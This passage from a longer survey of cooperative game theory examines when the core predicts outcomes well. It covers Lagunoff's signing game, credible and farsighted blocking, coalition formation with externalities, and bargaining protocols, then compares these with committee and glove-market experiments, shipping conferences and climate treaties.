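In 1994 Roger Lagunoff published a game that seemed to lead to the core without any such protection. The players start from an existing outcome, the status quo. In turn, each publicly names a contract, which specifies a coalition and a division for its members, or votes to keep the status quo. A contract takes effect if all its members name it, and anyone it leaves out gets what they can earn alone. If no contract takes effect, the status quo stays. Lagunoff argued that a status quo survives if and only if it is in the core.

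Platt found a counterexample. Each of three players earns 0 alone. Players 1 and 2 can get up to 2 each as a pair, as can players 1 and 3, while players 2 and 3 can get up to 3 each. All three together can share 6, with at most 4 for any one of them. Players 1 and 3 can block the status quo of (1, 4, 1) because they could leave with 2 each.

Suppose the players move in the order 1, 2, 3. Player 2 plans to vote for the status quo unless player 1 names the contract with player 3. In that case, player 2 will name a contract with player 3 that pays 3 to each of them. We can check the plan by working backwards:

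1. If both contracts are on the table, player 3 can choose 2 from player 1 or 3 from player 2, so she signs with player 2.
2. Player 2 is willing to make his offer, because he gets 3 from it and would get 0 if players 1 and 3 left together.
3. Player 1 expects to end up alone with 0 if he names the contract, so he votes for the status quo and keeps 1.

The outcome (1, 4, 1) therefore survives, and player 2 never has to make the offer. He would not make it without the threat from player 1, since it would lower his payoff by 1. Lagunoff overlooked this, assuming that if players 2 and 3 would sign after player 1's proposal, they would also sign without it. Platt shows that no other outcome is possible when the players move in this order, and that small changes in the payoffs make no difference. Even the bargaining set does not include (1, 4, 1), because player 2 cannot match player 1's offer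 to player 3 and still keep his 4.

The counterexample depends on player 2 moving between the other two, because if he moves last, players 1 and 3 have already signed, and if he moves first, he has to decide on his offer before he knows whether he needs it. Platt also constructed a four-player example in which a status quo outside the core survives in every order of moves, but only if indifferent players break ties in a particular way.

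A defender of the core can add that players 1 and 3 could sign in private. Lagunoff's rules, however, give player 2 a public warning and time to respond. The objection is therefore stronger for public negotiations, such as those in a legislature, than for those where two parties can sign before anyone else hears about it.

### Blocks that would not last

The core tests the grand coalition's agreement against every smaller group but does not test the smaller groups' agreements in the same way. Suppose four players share 12 equally. Players 1, 2 and 3 could earn 12 without player 4, and they consider dividing it as (3.5, 3.5, 5). But players 1 and 2 could earn 8 as a pair, so they would abandon player 3 and take 4 each. Player 3 expects this and does not sign. The equal division may now look safe, since the three-player group that threatened it would break up.

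The original contract isn't safe, because players 1 and 2 can leave the grand coalition directly and take 4 each. A block is credible if no group within the departing coalition has a credible block against the new contract. Ray proves that any contract that can be blocked can also be blocked credibly.

- Suppose coalition T blocks a division x with a contract z, but the block is not credible.
- Then some group W inside T has a credible block against z, with a contract w that pays all its members more than z does.
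- The members of W prefer w to z and z to x. They therefore prefer w to x and could have used it to block x themselves.

If a coalition can block an outcome, then some coalition can block it credibly, so requiring blocks to be credible does not change the core. Ray and Vohra prove a similar result for players who look many steps ahead, as long as there are no externalities, every subgroup is free to leave, and coalitions can only split into smaller ones.

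The last step of Ray's proof requires that W itself could have blocked the original outcome. Ray and Vohra describe a political model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues (2008) where this fails. Politicians 1, 2 and 3 have power 4, 5 and 6, and those who govern divide 1 unit in proportion to their power. A group with more than half the power in the government can throw out the rest. Politicians 1 and 2 could govern without politician 3 and raise their shares from 4/15 and 5/15 to 4/9 and 5/9. But politician 2 would then have 5 of the pair's total power of 9 and could throw out politician 1, so politician 1 refuses. The weaker member of any pair has the same problem, so the three stay together although any pair could block.

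At the start, player 2 had only 5 of the 15 units of power, so he could not have taken everything. But this example is only a weak objection to the core when contracts bind, because player 2 could sign a promise not to throw out player 1.

The proof also fails when a member of the departing coalition can join an outsider. In the twelve-unit example at a = 6, player 1 could defend (8, 2, 2) by threatening to lure player 3 away from player 2. Players 1 and 3 could not have blocked (8, 2, 2), because they already received 10 together.

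Platt reports that Joseph Greenberg concluded in 1990 that the core describes negotiations in which the members of a departing coalition commit never to deal with outsiders, although they may still renegotiate among themselves. A binding contract between players 2 and 3 commits them in this way, but a provisional one does not.

John Harsanyi in 1974 and Michael Chwe in 1994 asked what players would do if they cared only about where a chain of moves ends. In a farsighted objection, a coalition starts a chain of moves, and every group that moves prefers the final outcome to the one it moves away from. Suppose outcome A gives two players payoffs of (1, 1). Player 1 can change A to B, which gives (0, 0), and player 2 can then change B to C, which gives (10, 10). A is in the core because player 1 loses by moving to B. But a player 1 who thinks ahead would move to B, since player 2 will then move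 to C.

The core seems too permissive here only because the players cannot sign a contract to go straight to C. If they could, they would block A together.

Farsighted solutions can also fail to identify which chain the players should expect. Suppose player 2 can also move from B to D, which pays (0, 20). Player 1 should now stay at A. Harsanyi's farsighted version of the stable set still rules out A, because one favourable chain is enough to do so. Chwe's largest consistent set keeps A, because one bad chain is enough to deter player 1. But Chwe's solution also keeps A if C pays (10, 20) and D pays (0, 10), even though player 2 would then choose C and player 1 should move.

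In an even stranger example from Ray and Vohra, players 1, 2 and 3 can earn 6 together and player 4 adds nothing to any coalition, yet one farsighted stable set gives player 4 a payoff of 4. The chain of moves leading to that payoff starts with player 4 deciding what the other three receive. Ray and Vohra conclude that a model of foresight has to specify who can move at each point.

Externalities cause a further problem, because a departing coalition's payoff depends on how the outsiders respond. The recursive core accounts for this response.

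### Games where several coalitions form

The core usually describes how the grand coalition divides its value, but people mostly organise themselves into several smaller groups. Maskin (2016), in *How Can Cooperative Game Theory Be Made More Relevant to Economics?*, argues that theory can explain this when coalitions produce externalities. In his example, three players can produce public goods. Players 1 and 2 earn 12 as a pair, players 1 and 3 earn 13, players 2 and 3 earn 14, and all three together earn 24. A player alone produces nothing, but gets 9 by free-riding if the other two form a pair.

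Suppose the players arrive at the negotiations in the order 1, 2, 3, and player 1 makes player 2 an offer before player 3 arrives.

1. If player 2 refuses, players 1 and 2 compete for player 3. Player 1 would pay her up to 4, since he earns 13 with her and 9 if she joins player 2. By the same reasoning, player 2 would pay up to 5. He wins by paying 4 and keeps 10. Player 3 accepts because, with players 1 and 2 unpaired, she has nobody to free-ride on.
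2. Player 1 must therefore offer player 2 at least 10.
3. If players 1 and 2 sign, player 3 can get 9 by staying out, so player 1 must offer her 9 to join.
4. That leaves player 1 with 24 − 10 − 9 = 5. He does better by letting players 2 and 3 pair up and free-riding for 9.

The payoffs are (9, 10, 4), which add up to 23 instead of 24. Maskin reaches a similar conclusion for the other five orders of arrival.

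The core does not contradict the non-cooperative objection if the analyst accounts for how outsiders respond when valuing each coalition. When one player leaves, the other two earn at least 12 as a pair and nothing apart, so they stay together. Each player can therefore get 9 by leaving. Keeping all three together would take 27, but only 24 is available, so the core is empty. An analyst who assumed that outsiders always separate would give a lone player a value of 0 and find a large core that includes (8, 8, 8).

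Maskin's broader objection still holds. An empty core does not predict that players 2 and 3 will pair up, or that player 3 will get only 4. The c-core, which lets players split into separate groups when that pays more in total, does not predict this either, because a pair and a free-rider together earn at most 23, less than all three earn by cooperating. Maskin considers predicting that several coalitions will form perhaps the most important open problem in cooperative theory.

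His account also leaves out what could happen after players 2 and 3 sign. All three players would then gain by replacing that contract with one for the grand coalition, which would give them an extra unit to share. Whether they can do this depends on whether their contracts can be changed later.

### The order of offers and the cost of delay

In 1993 Kalyan Chatterjee, Bhaskar Dutta, Debraj Ray and Kunal Sengupta published a model in which the order of offers affects which coalition forms. One player proposes a coalition and a division of its value, and the other members answer in turn. If all of them accept, they leave with their shares. Otherwise, the first player to refuse makes the next proposal. Each refusal delays agreement by one round, and a unit received one round later is worth only d now. In Akira Okada's 1996 model, a random draw chooses the proposer in every round, so refusing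 an offer does not give a player the right to propose next. The results below are for stationary strategies in both models.

For both rules, if the players are patient enough, the grand coalition forms immediately, whoever proposes first, only if

v(N)/n ≥ v(S)/s for every coalition S with s members.

Ray and Vohra prove this for a wider class of rules. If the grand coalition always forms, what players can demand depends only on their chances of making the next proposal, which are the same for everybody, so patient players share almost equally. But if some coalition had a higher value per head than the grand coalition, a proposer in that coalition would leave the others out. Chatterjee and colleagues and Okada show that the converse holds in their models.

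In the twelve-unit example, the condition is 12/3 ≥ a/2, or a ≤ 8, which is also the condition for a non-empty core. When it holds, patient players get about 4 each, and this division is in the core. At a = 10, two players sign without the third. They get about 5 each under the first-refuser rule, while under the random draw the proposer gets about 6.67 and the partner about 3.33.

When the players' positions differ, the condition can fail even though the core is not empty. In the earlier example where players 1 and 2 are the only pair that can earn anything, their 9 units come to 4.5 per player, while the grand coalition's 12 come to 4.

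Under the first-refuser rule with d = 0.9, player 1 signs with player 2 alone, pays him 4.26 and keeps 4.74. To bring in player 3, he would have to pay her 3.13, because she could refuse and make the next proposal herself. She would add only 3 to the total, so he leaves her out, and the players lose those 3 units. Under the random draw with the same d, the grand coalition forms about 97% of the time.

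The choice of rule matters even more in the glove market with one right-glove owner and two left-glove owners, where the core gives the right-glove owner all 12. Under the first-refuser rule, she and one left-glove owner get about 6 each if they are patient. She cannot play the left-glove owners off against each other, because whichever one refuses her offer proposes next. Under the random draw, a left-glove owner who refuses may not get another offer, so the right-glove owner's expected payoff approaches 12 as d approaches 1, as in the core.

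Montero (2021), in *Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities*, compares the two rules more generally. The random draw tends to favour proposers and the first-refuser rule responders, but neither is always more efficient. She also shows that if the random draw leads all players to sign one contract immediately, their expected payoffs must still be in the core of a related game, where each coalition's value is what it would earn in equilibrium.

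### Binding agreements that waste value

Ray and Vohra challenged the Coase theorem in 1997 with a model in which all the players start by negotiating together. Any group can leave, and groups can split further but never merge again. Before leaving, a group predicts the final arrangement.

A public-good example from their later survey shows what can go wrong. It differs only slightly from the three-firm market:

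| Arrangement | Market: payoff per player | Public good: payoff per player |
|---|---|---|
| All three together | 12 | 12 |
| One alone | 16 | 16 |
| Each of the two who stay together | 8 | 7 |
| All separate | 9 | 6 |

In the market, the two firms left behind separate, so leaving the cartel is unprofitable. In the public-good example, the two players left behind stay together because each gets 7 that way and only 6 if they separate, so whoever leaves keeps the 16. A total of 36 is too small to give all three players 16, so somebody leaves and the total falls to 30. The players lose these 6 units even though they have complete information and a court that enforces their contracts.

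Ray and Vohra proved that with three or more players, small changes in the payoffs do not always remove this kind of inefficiency. In a market of identical firms, they found that an efficient agreement exists with three, four or nine firms but not with five to eight. The cartel of all the firms lasts when the smaller cartels that might replace it would themselves break up.

Ray and Vohra (1999), in *A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures*, studied similar examples in a bargaining game where the first player to refuse makes the next proposal. They acknowledge that renegotiation complicates the argument. Two players could try to lure back the one who left, but he would give up his bargaining advantage by returning, and another player might then leave to gain it.

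Their 2013 survey shows how much depends on the length of the contracts. Suppose that agreements in the public-good example last one period and the players are fairly patient. If one player leaves, the other two then separate, giving up 1 each for a period, so that all three can sign again. The player who left gets 16 and then 6 instead of 12 in both periods, which is worse if d is above 2/3, so the full agreement lasts. If a lone player could get 19 instead of 16, however, leaving would be better for any d below 1. The players would repeatedly leave, separate and sign again, and average about 9.67 each.

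If contracts are permanent unless their signatories agree to change them, patient players often eliminate the waste. The laundry and the factories, for example, could replace a two-party contract with one for all three. The first contract protects its signatories because the third party cannot lure either of them away. Ray and Vohra report that without externalities, this kind of renegotiation eventually leads to an efficient outcome under fairly mild conditions.

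When there are externalities, players who can sign binding agreements may still end up with an inefficient outcome. In one of Ray and Vohra's examples, players 1 and 2 are partners and earn 5 each, while player 3 gets 0. Each would earn 6 if all three were separate, but players 2 and 3 would then form a partnership that gives them 10 each and leaves player 1 with 0. Player 1 therefore refuses to dissolve the old partnership. A contract in which players 2 and 3 promised not to become partners would solve the problem, and the argument for the core allows such a contract. Ray and Vohra point out that courts may be unwilling to enforce a promise like this forever.

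Gavan (2025), in *Negotiated Binding Agreements*, shows that even two players can reach an inefficient agreement. In each round of his game, every player names an action, and the actions become binding once every player repeats their choice from the previous round. Players lose nothing by delaying, and they may name only actions they could end up agreeing to. Gavan proves that any pure-strategy Nash equilibrium of the original game can become the binding agreement. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players can therefore sign a contract to defect, because neither gains by naming "cooperate" if they expect the other to keep naming "defect". Allowing payments between the players does not change this.

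This is another form of the signing game's no-agreement equilibrium, and it is just as implausible if the players can talk. When Gavan lets groups change their negotiating plans jointly, the agreements that survive are consistent with the beta-core, although in some games none survive.

### How much the answer depends on the rules

Defenders of the core can reply that most of these objections depend on particular rules. Lagunoff's status quo survives if player 2 moves second but not if he moves last. The right-glove owner gets 6 or 12 depending on who speaks after a refusal. An analyst usually has a rough idea of what each group could earn but seldom knows who will make the third offer, and the core does not require knowing that.

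Ray and Vohra accept that the predictions of bargaining models often depend on details of procedure, so they look for predictions that hold under many procedures. For games in which all players are alike, and under some conditions on the payoffs, they show that the same coalition sizes are an equilibrium outcome whenever a player who rejects a proposal has a better than even chance of making the next one.

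Even so, different methods can disagree about simple games. *Equilibrium Coalition Structures in Three-Player Symmetric Games* (2025) gives an example where a pair earns 6 and the player left out earns 0.1, all three together earn 8.1, and each player earns 2 if all are separate. Ray and Vohra's bargaining model predicts a pair, since its members get 3 each, compared with 2.7 each if all three cooperate. Their 1997 model, based on blocking, allows all three to stay together with payoffs of (0.1, 4, 4). Neither player with 4 can do better in a pair, because the partner would get less than 2 and would leave to earn 2 alone.

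Maskin, although a critic of cooperative theory, concedes that adding a single strategy to a non-cooperative game can destroy a Nash equilibrium and change the prediction abruptly, even if the new strategy gives almost the same payoffs as an old one. Cooperative theory is also more general, because many different games share the same coalition values. When there are externalities, however, the core depends on a forecast of what players outside a coalition will do. In Maskin's example, that forecast determines whether the core is empty or includes (8, 8, 8).

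## Comparing the core's predictions with experiments, cartels and treaties

Since the 1970s, researchers have tested the core by watching people make enforceable deals for money. Many early experiments used committees, whose votes were binding because the experimenter paid every member according to the option a majority chose. Members could not pay each other, so an option was in the core if no majority preferred another option to it.

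### Committees choosing a point

Fiorina and Plott (1978), in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule*, asked groups of five to choose a point on a blackboard. Each member had a favourite point and earned less the farther the group's choice was from it. Any member could propose a point, and the group voted until a majority agreed to stop. In one arrangement, the core was a single point, one member's favourite, and the other four members' favourites were spaced evenly around it.

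Before their experiment, Fiorina and Plott suspected that models like the core had "little to recommend them other than logical rigor" (quoted by Hersch and Houser in *From Models to Experiments; James Buchanan and Charles Plott*). But the core predicted the groups' choices better than the other theories they tested. Groups finished an average of 4.8 units from the core when the stakes were high and over 20 units when they were low, on a board where some members' favourite points were more than 140 units apart. These distances come from *Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules* by Kormendi and Plott (1980), who repeated the experiment with business students.

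Kormendi and Plott rewarded students with course credit, based on how each did compared with students in the same position on other committees. Their groups finished 2.2 units from the core, although nobody supervised the meetings. In other committees, only one member could propose amendments, which makes the core a line from the original core point to that member's favourite point. When those two points were far apart, the committees' choices moved roughly 50 units from the original core point but stayed within about 5 units of the line. Choices can fall near a long line more easily than near a single point, but the core did predict the direction in which the new rule moved them.

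Fiorina and Plott also moved one member's favourite point slightly, which left the committee with no core. The groups' choices still ended up surprisingly close to the old core point, whereas they should have scattered if an empty core meant endless recontracting. An empty core is therefore a poor predictor of disorder, at least when a small change in preferences has emptied it.

The rule for ending a meeting also affects what the group chooses. Dougherty, Kisaalita and colleagues (2018), in *Stopping rules for majority voting*, ran Fiorina and Plott's two arrangements with 49 groups. Ending by majority vote or after 15 minutes gave similar results. When a chair decided when to stop, the choices favoured the chair, and voting could last more than three times as many rounds. Chairs who held out for more rounds did not get outcomes closer to their own favourite points.

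Each of these committees made only one decision. In *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited*, Sauermann (2016) had committees with fixed preferences decide repeatedly, and their choices moved away from the core over time. Many real committees also meet repeatedly, so this is probably the more worrying result for the core's predictions.

### When other options attract the group

*Taking Others into Account* (Sauermann and Kaiser, 2010) describes a 1984 experiment by Cheryl Eavey and Gary Miller that set the core against an equal division. Committees of three players chose one of ten options by majority vote. The core option paid player 1 $19.60, player 2 $12.45 and player 3 only $2.65, while another option paid each player $12.20. Eight of ten committees chose the equal option and two chose the core.

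Player 2 gave up only 25 cents by voting for equality. In a similar experiment by Mark Isaac and Charles Plott, equality cost one player $7, and 5 of 12 committees departed from the core. So people seem willing to pay for fairness, but less often when it is expensive. The equal option in Eavey and Miller's experiment also had the highest total payoff ($36.60 against $34.70). If the players could have signed a contract with side payments, all three could have blocked the core option by choosing the equal one and sharing the extra $1.90. The ban on side payments may therefore explain part of the core's apparent failure.

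Sauermann and Kaiser tried to separate these motives in five-person committees. The 120 students saw everyone's payoffs and voted anonymously by computer. The model that fitted best combined self-interest with a dislike of earning more or less than the group's average.

Fairness does not explain every departure from the core. In McKelvey and Ordeshook's *Some Experimental Ambiguities with Respect to the Core*, groups of five decided which of five bills to pass, and any majority could sign a binding agreement on some or all of the bills. Only 19 of 42 groups reached the core. In one version, two of seven groups did. When McKelvey and Ordeshook replaced the bills in that version with a list of 26 complete packages, all seven new groups chose the core. With separate bills, two players could easily trade votes on a pair of bills and overlook the effect on the whole package.

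In another game with 14 options, 18 of 30 groups chose the core. Seven of the other 12 settled on an option that was good for three players and bad for two. Only two options could beat it, and both needed the votes of the same three players, one of whom ranked them low. The argument for the core assumes that the members of such a group will find each other and act together. Groups chose the core more often when members knew only their own rankings (75%) than when they knew everyone's (43%). McKelvey and Ordeshook suggest that players who had to ask about each other's preferences learned more about which coalitions were possible.

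### Bargaining with one strong player

The glove market is a harder test of the core, because the core gives everything to the owner of the only right glove. Murnighan and Roth had one strong player bargain with two weaker ones in *The Effects of Communication and Information Availability in an Experimental Study* (1977), under six combinations of rules about what the players knew and whether they could talk. The strong player averaged about 65 points out of 100, close to the Shapley value of 66.7 and far from the core's 100.

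Murnighan and Roth (1980), in *Effects of Group Size and Communication Availability on Coalition Bargaining*, then varied the number of players. They used shoes instead of gloves. One player owned a right shoe, the others each owned a left shoe, and any pair sold for 100 points. Fifty groups of three to seven male students made ten deals each, and half of the groups could send each other written messages. These are the strong player's average payoffs:

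| Players | Without messages | With messages | Shapley value | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.8 | 57.7 | 66.7 | 100 |
| 4 | 80.5 | 77.2 | 75.0 | 100 |
| 5 | 83.2 | 71.8 | 80.0 | 100 |
| 6 | 85.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 | 100 |
| 7 | 95.4 | 78.8 | 85.7 | 100 |

Only 12 of the 500 deals gave the strong player all 100 points, and another 48 gave at least 99. Of these 60 deals, 34 came from the seven-person groups without messages, which made 50 deals in total. The grand coalition signed only 17 of the 500 deals, but this lost no value because a third shoe adds nothing to a pair.

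The strong player started with the same average of 70.6 points in groups with and without messages. By the tenth deal, the average had risen to 86.8 without messages, as the weaker players undercut each other, but only to 73.4 with messages. In many of the messages, weaker players urged each other to hold out, and one wrote, "It's for our own good!" In the five-person and seven-person groups, the strong player earned less when there were more such messages.

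This is a problem for the core, which assumes that groups can talk and sign agreements freely but predicted best when the players could do little more than exchange offers. The core does not account for the weaker players' attempts to organise, just as it did not account for the cartel of left-glove owners. Collusion mattered less in the market experiment by Yan and colleagues, so the size of the problem depends on how people trade. *How communication links influence coalition bargaining* (2003) also found that limiting who could talk to whom strongly affected three-person bargaining, and not always as theory predicted.

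### Choosing an agent to divide the money

John Nash, Rosemarie Nagel, Axel Ockenfels and Reinhard Selten published an experiment in 2012 in which three players could form a coalition without negotiating a contract. A player could accept another as their agent, and the final agent divided the coalition's earnings however they liked. The same three people played many rounds, so an agent who kept too much could lose the others' support.

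The groups usually cooperated and earned most of the available money. In single rounds, strong players who became agents often took shares near the Shapley value or the nucleolus. Over all rounds, however, equal division predicted payoffs better than the other theories did for about 80% of groups, since players tended to vote out selfish agents. The threat of being voted out seems to have mattered more than what each pair could earn. Agents could divide the money however they liked, so the players lacked the enforceable contracts that the core assumes.

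In 2023, Michela Chessa, Nobuyuki Hanaki, Aymeric Lardon and Takashi Yamada tested two bargaining games from the Nash program whose equilibria give the Shapley value on average. Players propose divisions in Hart and Mas-Colell's game and state demands in Eyal Winter's. Hart and Mas-Colell's game led to more cooperation, but when the grand coalition formed, Winter's game gave payoffs that better reflected the players' bargaining power. Since the results differed despite the same theoretical prediction, the bargaining procedure may be the reason a cooperative solution fails in the laboratory.

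The core has predicted outcomes well where the organisers designed the procedure around it. In Plott and Merlob's *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, a designer who knew little about the members' preferences chose the subcommittees, their chairs and their voting rules. The core of the resulting game accurately predicted what the group chose.

### Shipping cartels and the empty core

Telser and other economists have argued that some cartels exist because their markets have an empty core. The usual example is the shipping conference, an agreement in which shipping lines on a route fixed freight rates and often divided up the sailings. Conferences began in the 1870s, and many governments exempted them from competition law.

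The argument depends on ships being large and hard to divide. Suppose a voyage costs 6, a ship holds two loads, and three merchants each gain 7 from having a load delivered. Ships are plentiful and sail for any payment that covers the cost. One merchant alone gains 1, two sharing a ship gain 8 together, and all three gain 9 together, because the third load needs a second voyage. In the core, each pair must receive at least 8. Each merchant belongs to two of the three pairs, so all three together must receive at least half of 24, or 12. They have only 9 to share, so the core is empty.

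Merchants A and B might share a ship and pay 3 each, while C pays 6 to sail alone. C can offer to share with A and pay 4 of the 6, which saves C 2 and A 1. B is then alone and can make the same kind of offer. To the shipping lines, this looks like a rate war to fill half-empty ships. With a fourth merchant, two full ships sail at 3 per load and the core is not empty, so whether the core is empty depends on demand.

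A conference could charge all three merchants 4 and forbid undercutting, but two merchants could still save 1 each by leaving to share a ship. Many conferences discouraged this with deferred rebates, which returned part of the freight charges months later, but only to merchants who had shipped nothing with outsiders. A rebate worth more than 1 to each merchant would keep them from leaving. Losing the rebate acts as a charge for leaving, which is the remedy proposed in core theory.

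But the same rebate would also help a monopoly. If the rebate were worth more than 3 to each merchant, the conference could charge 6 a load and earn 18 for voyages that cost 12. We therefore cannot tell why a cartel formed from its use of rebates, quotas and fixed rates.

William Sjostrom compared the two explanations in 1989 by asking where shipping conferences tended to adopt stronger agreements, and found that the evidence favoured the empty core. Stephen Craig Pirrong reached a similar view in 1992 by comparing scheduled shipping with bulk shipping, where one customer can often fill a ship and competition works without a cartel. But Fiona Scott Morton found that British conferences between 1879 and 1929 were more likely to start price wars against weak entrants than strong ones, which fits an attempt to drive out rivals. A conference worried about surplus ships would have reason to resist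 strong entrants too, although it might also start with the entrants it could defeat.

The European Union ended its exemption for shipping conferences in 2008. Scheduled shipping continued, which counts against the strong claim that scheduled service needs price fixing. But the lines also merged and formed alliances to share space on each other's ships, which is another way to avoid sailing half-empty. The same cartel can probably both prevent a rate war and overcharge customers, since firms that cooperate to prevent a rate war rarely have a reason to stop at the rate that covers their costs.

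### Climate treaties

The core and Nash equilibrium give opposite predictions about climate treaties. In the 1990s, Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens showed that full cooperation on pollution can be in the core if countries receive suitable transfers. Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco in 1993, and Scott Barrett in 1994, asked instead whether a single country would gain by leaving a treaty. They found that stable treaties tend to be small. In Barrett's model, large treaties can also be stable, but mainly when cooperation achieves little.

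A simple model produces both results. Suppose there are ten identical countries, and each unit of emission cuts is worth 1 to every country, wherever it happens. Cutting q units costs a country q²/2. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit, while each member of a treaty with k countries cuts k units, because the members maximize their combined gain. Without a treaty, each country gains 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. If all ten sign, they cut 100 units in total and gain 50 each.

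Now suppose one country leaves. What it gains depends on what the other nine do:

| What the others do | Payoff to the country that leaves | Largest treaty that lasts |
|---|---|---|
| All separate | 9.5 | 10 |
| Stay in the treaty | 81.5 | 3 |
| Leave too, as long as leaving pays | 65.5 | 8 |

Chander and Tulkens use the first assumption (the gamma rule). No group can then gain by leaving, so 50 each is in the core. Carraro, Siniscalco and Barrett use the second. In a treaty of four, each member gets 14 but could get 15.5 by leaving while the other three keep the treaty, so somebody leaves. In a treaty of three, nobody gains by leaving.

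The third row shows a chain of departures. After one country leaves, a second gains by following it, since it would get 65.5 instead of 41.5. The remaining eight stay, because another departure would lead to more until only five were left, and the country that started this would get 29.5 instead of 34. The two traditions thus disagree mainly about how the remaining countries would respond to a departure, and each assumes an extreme response. Nine countries that get 41.5 each are unlikely to break up and accept 9.5, unless they expect this to bring the tenth back, but they are also unlikely to carry on exactly as before.

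Some laboratory evidence supports the more optimistic forecast. Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl (2009) let players in a public-goods game set up an institution that punished members who failed to contribute. In theory, some players should have joined while others free-rode, but players were unwilling to set up an institution that left some of them out, and the ones they did set up usually included everybody. Chander's argument depends on this kind of refusal, though a few students in a laboratory can insist on full membership more easily than 200 governments can.

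Treaties are a weak test of either theory because they are only partly binding. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission limits for richer countries, but the United States never ratified it and Canada withdrew when it was on course to miss its target. Almost every country has joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, but each chooses its own target and has no legal duty to meet it. Any party can withdraw with a year's notice, as the United States has done twice, most recently in January 2026. The shortage of deep cuts is what free-riding models would lead us to expect, but it does not refute the core, which assumes that agreements are binding.

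Every country has joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It restricts trade with countries outside the treaty and pays poorer members to comply. The trade restrictions resemble a charge for leaving, and the payments resemble the transfers in Chander and Tulkens's model. However, replacing the chemicals cost little compared with the damage they caused, so several rich countries had good reason to act even without a treaty.

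The European Union's carbon market is closer to the conditions the core requires. Member states are subject to a common court, firms that emit more than their permits allow pay a fine of at least €100 for each excess tonne, and poorer states receive extra permits to sell. All member states take part, but they joined the Union for many other reasons and would have to leave it to leave the carbon market. Their participation is therefore weak evidence of whether they would sign a separate climate agreement.
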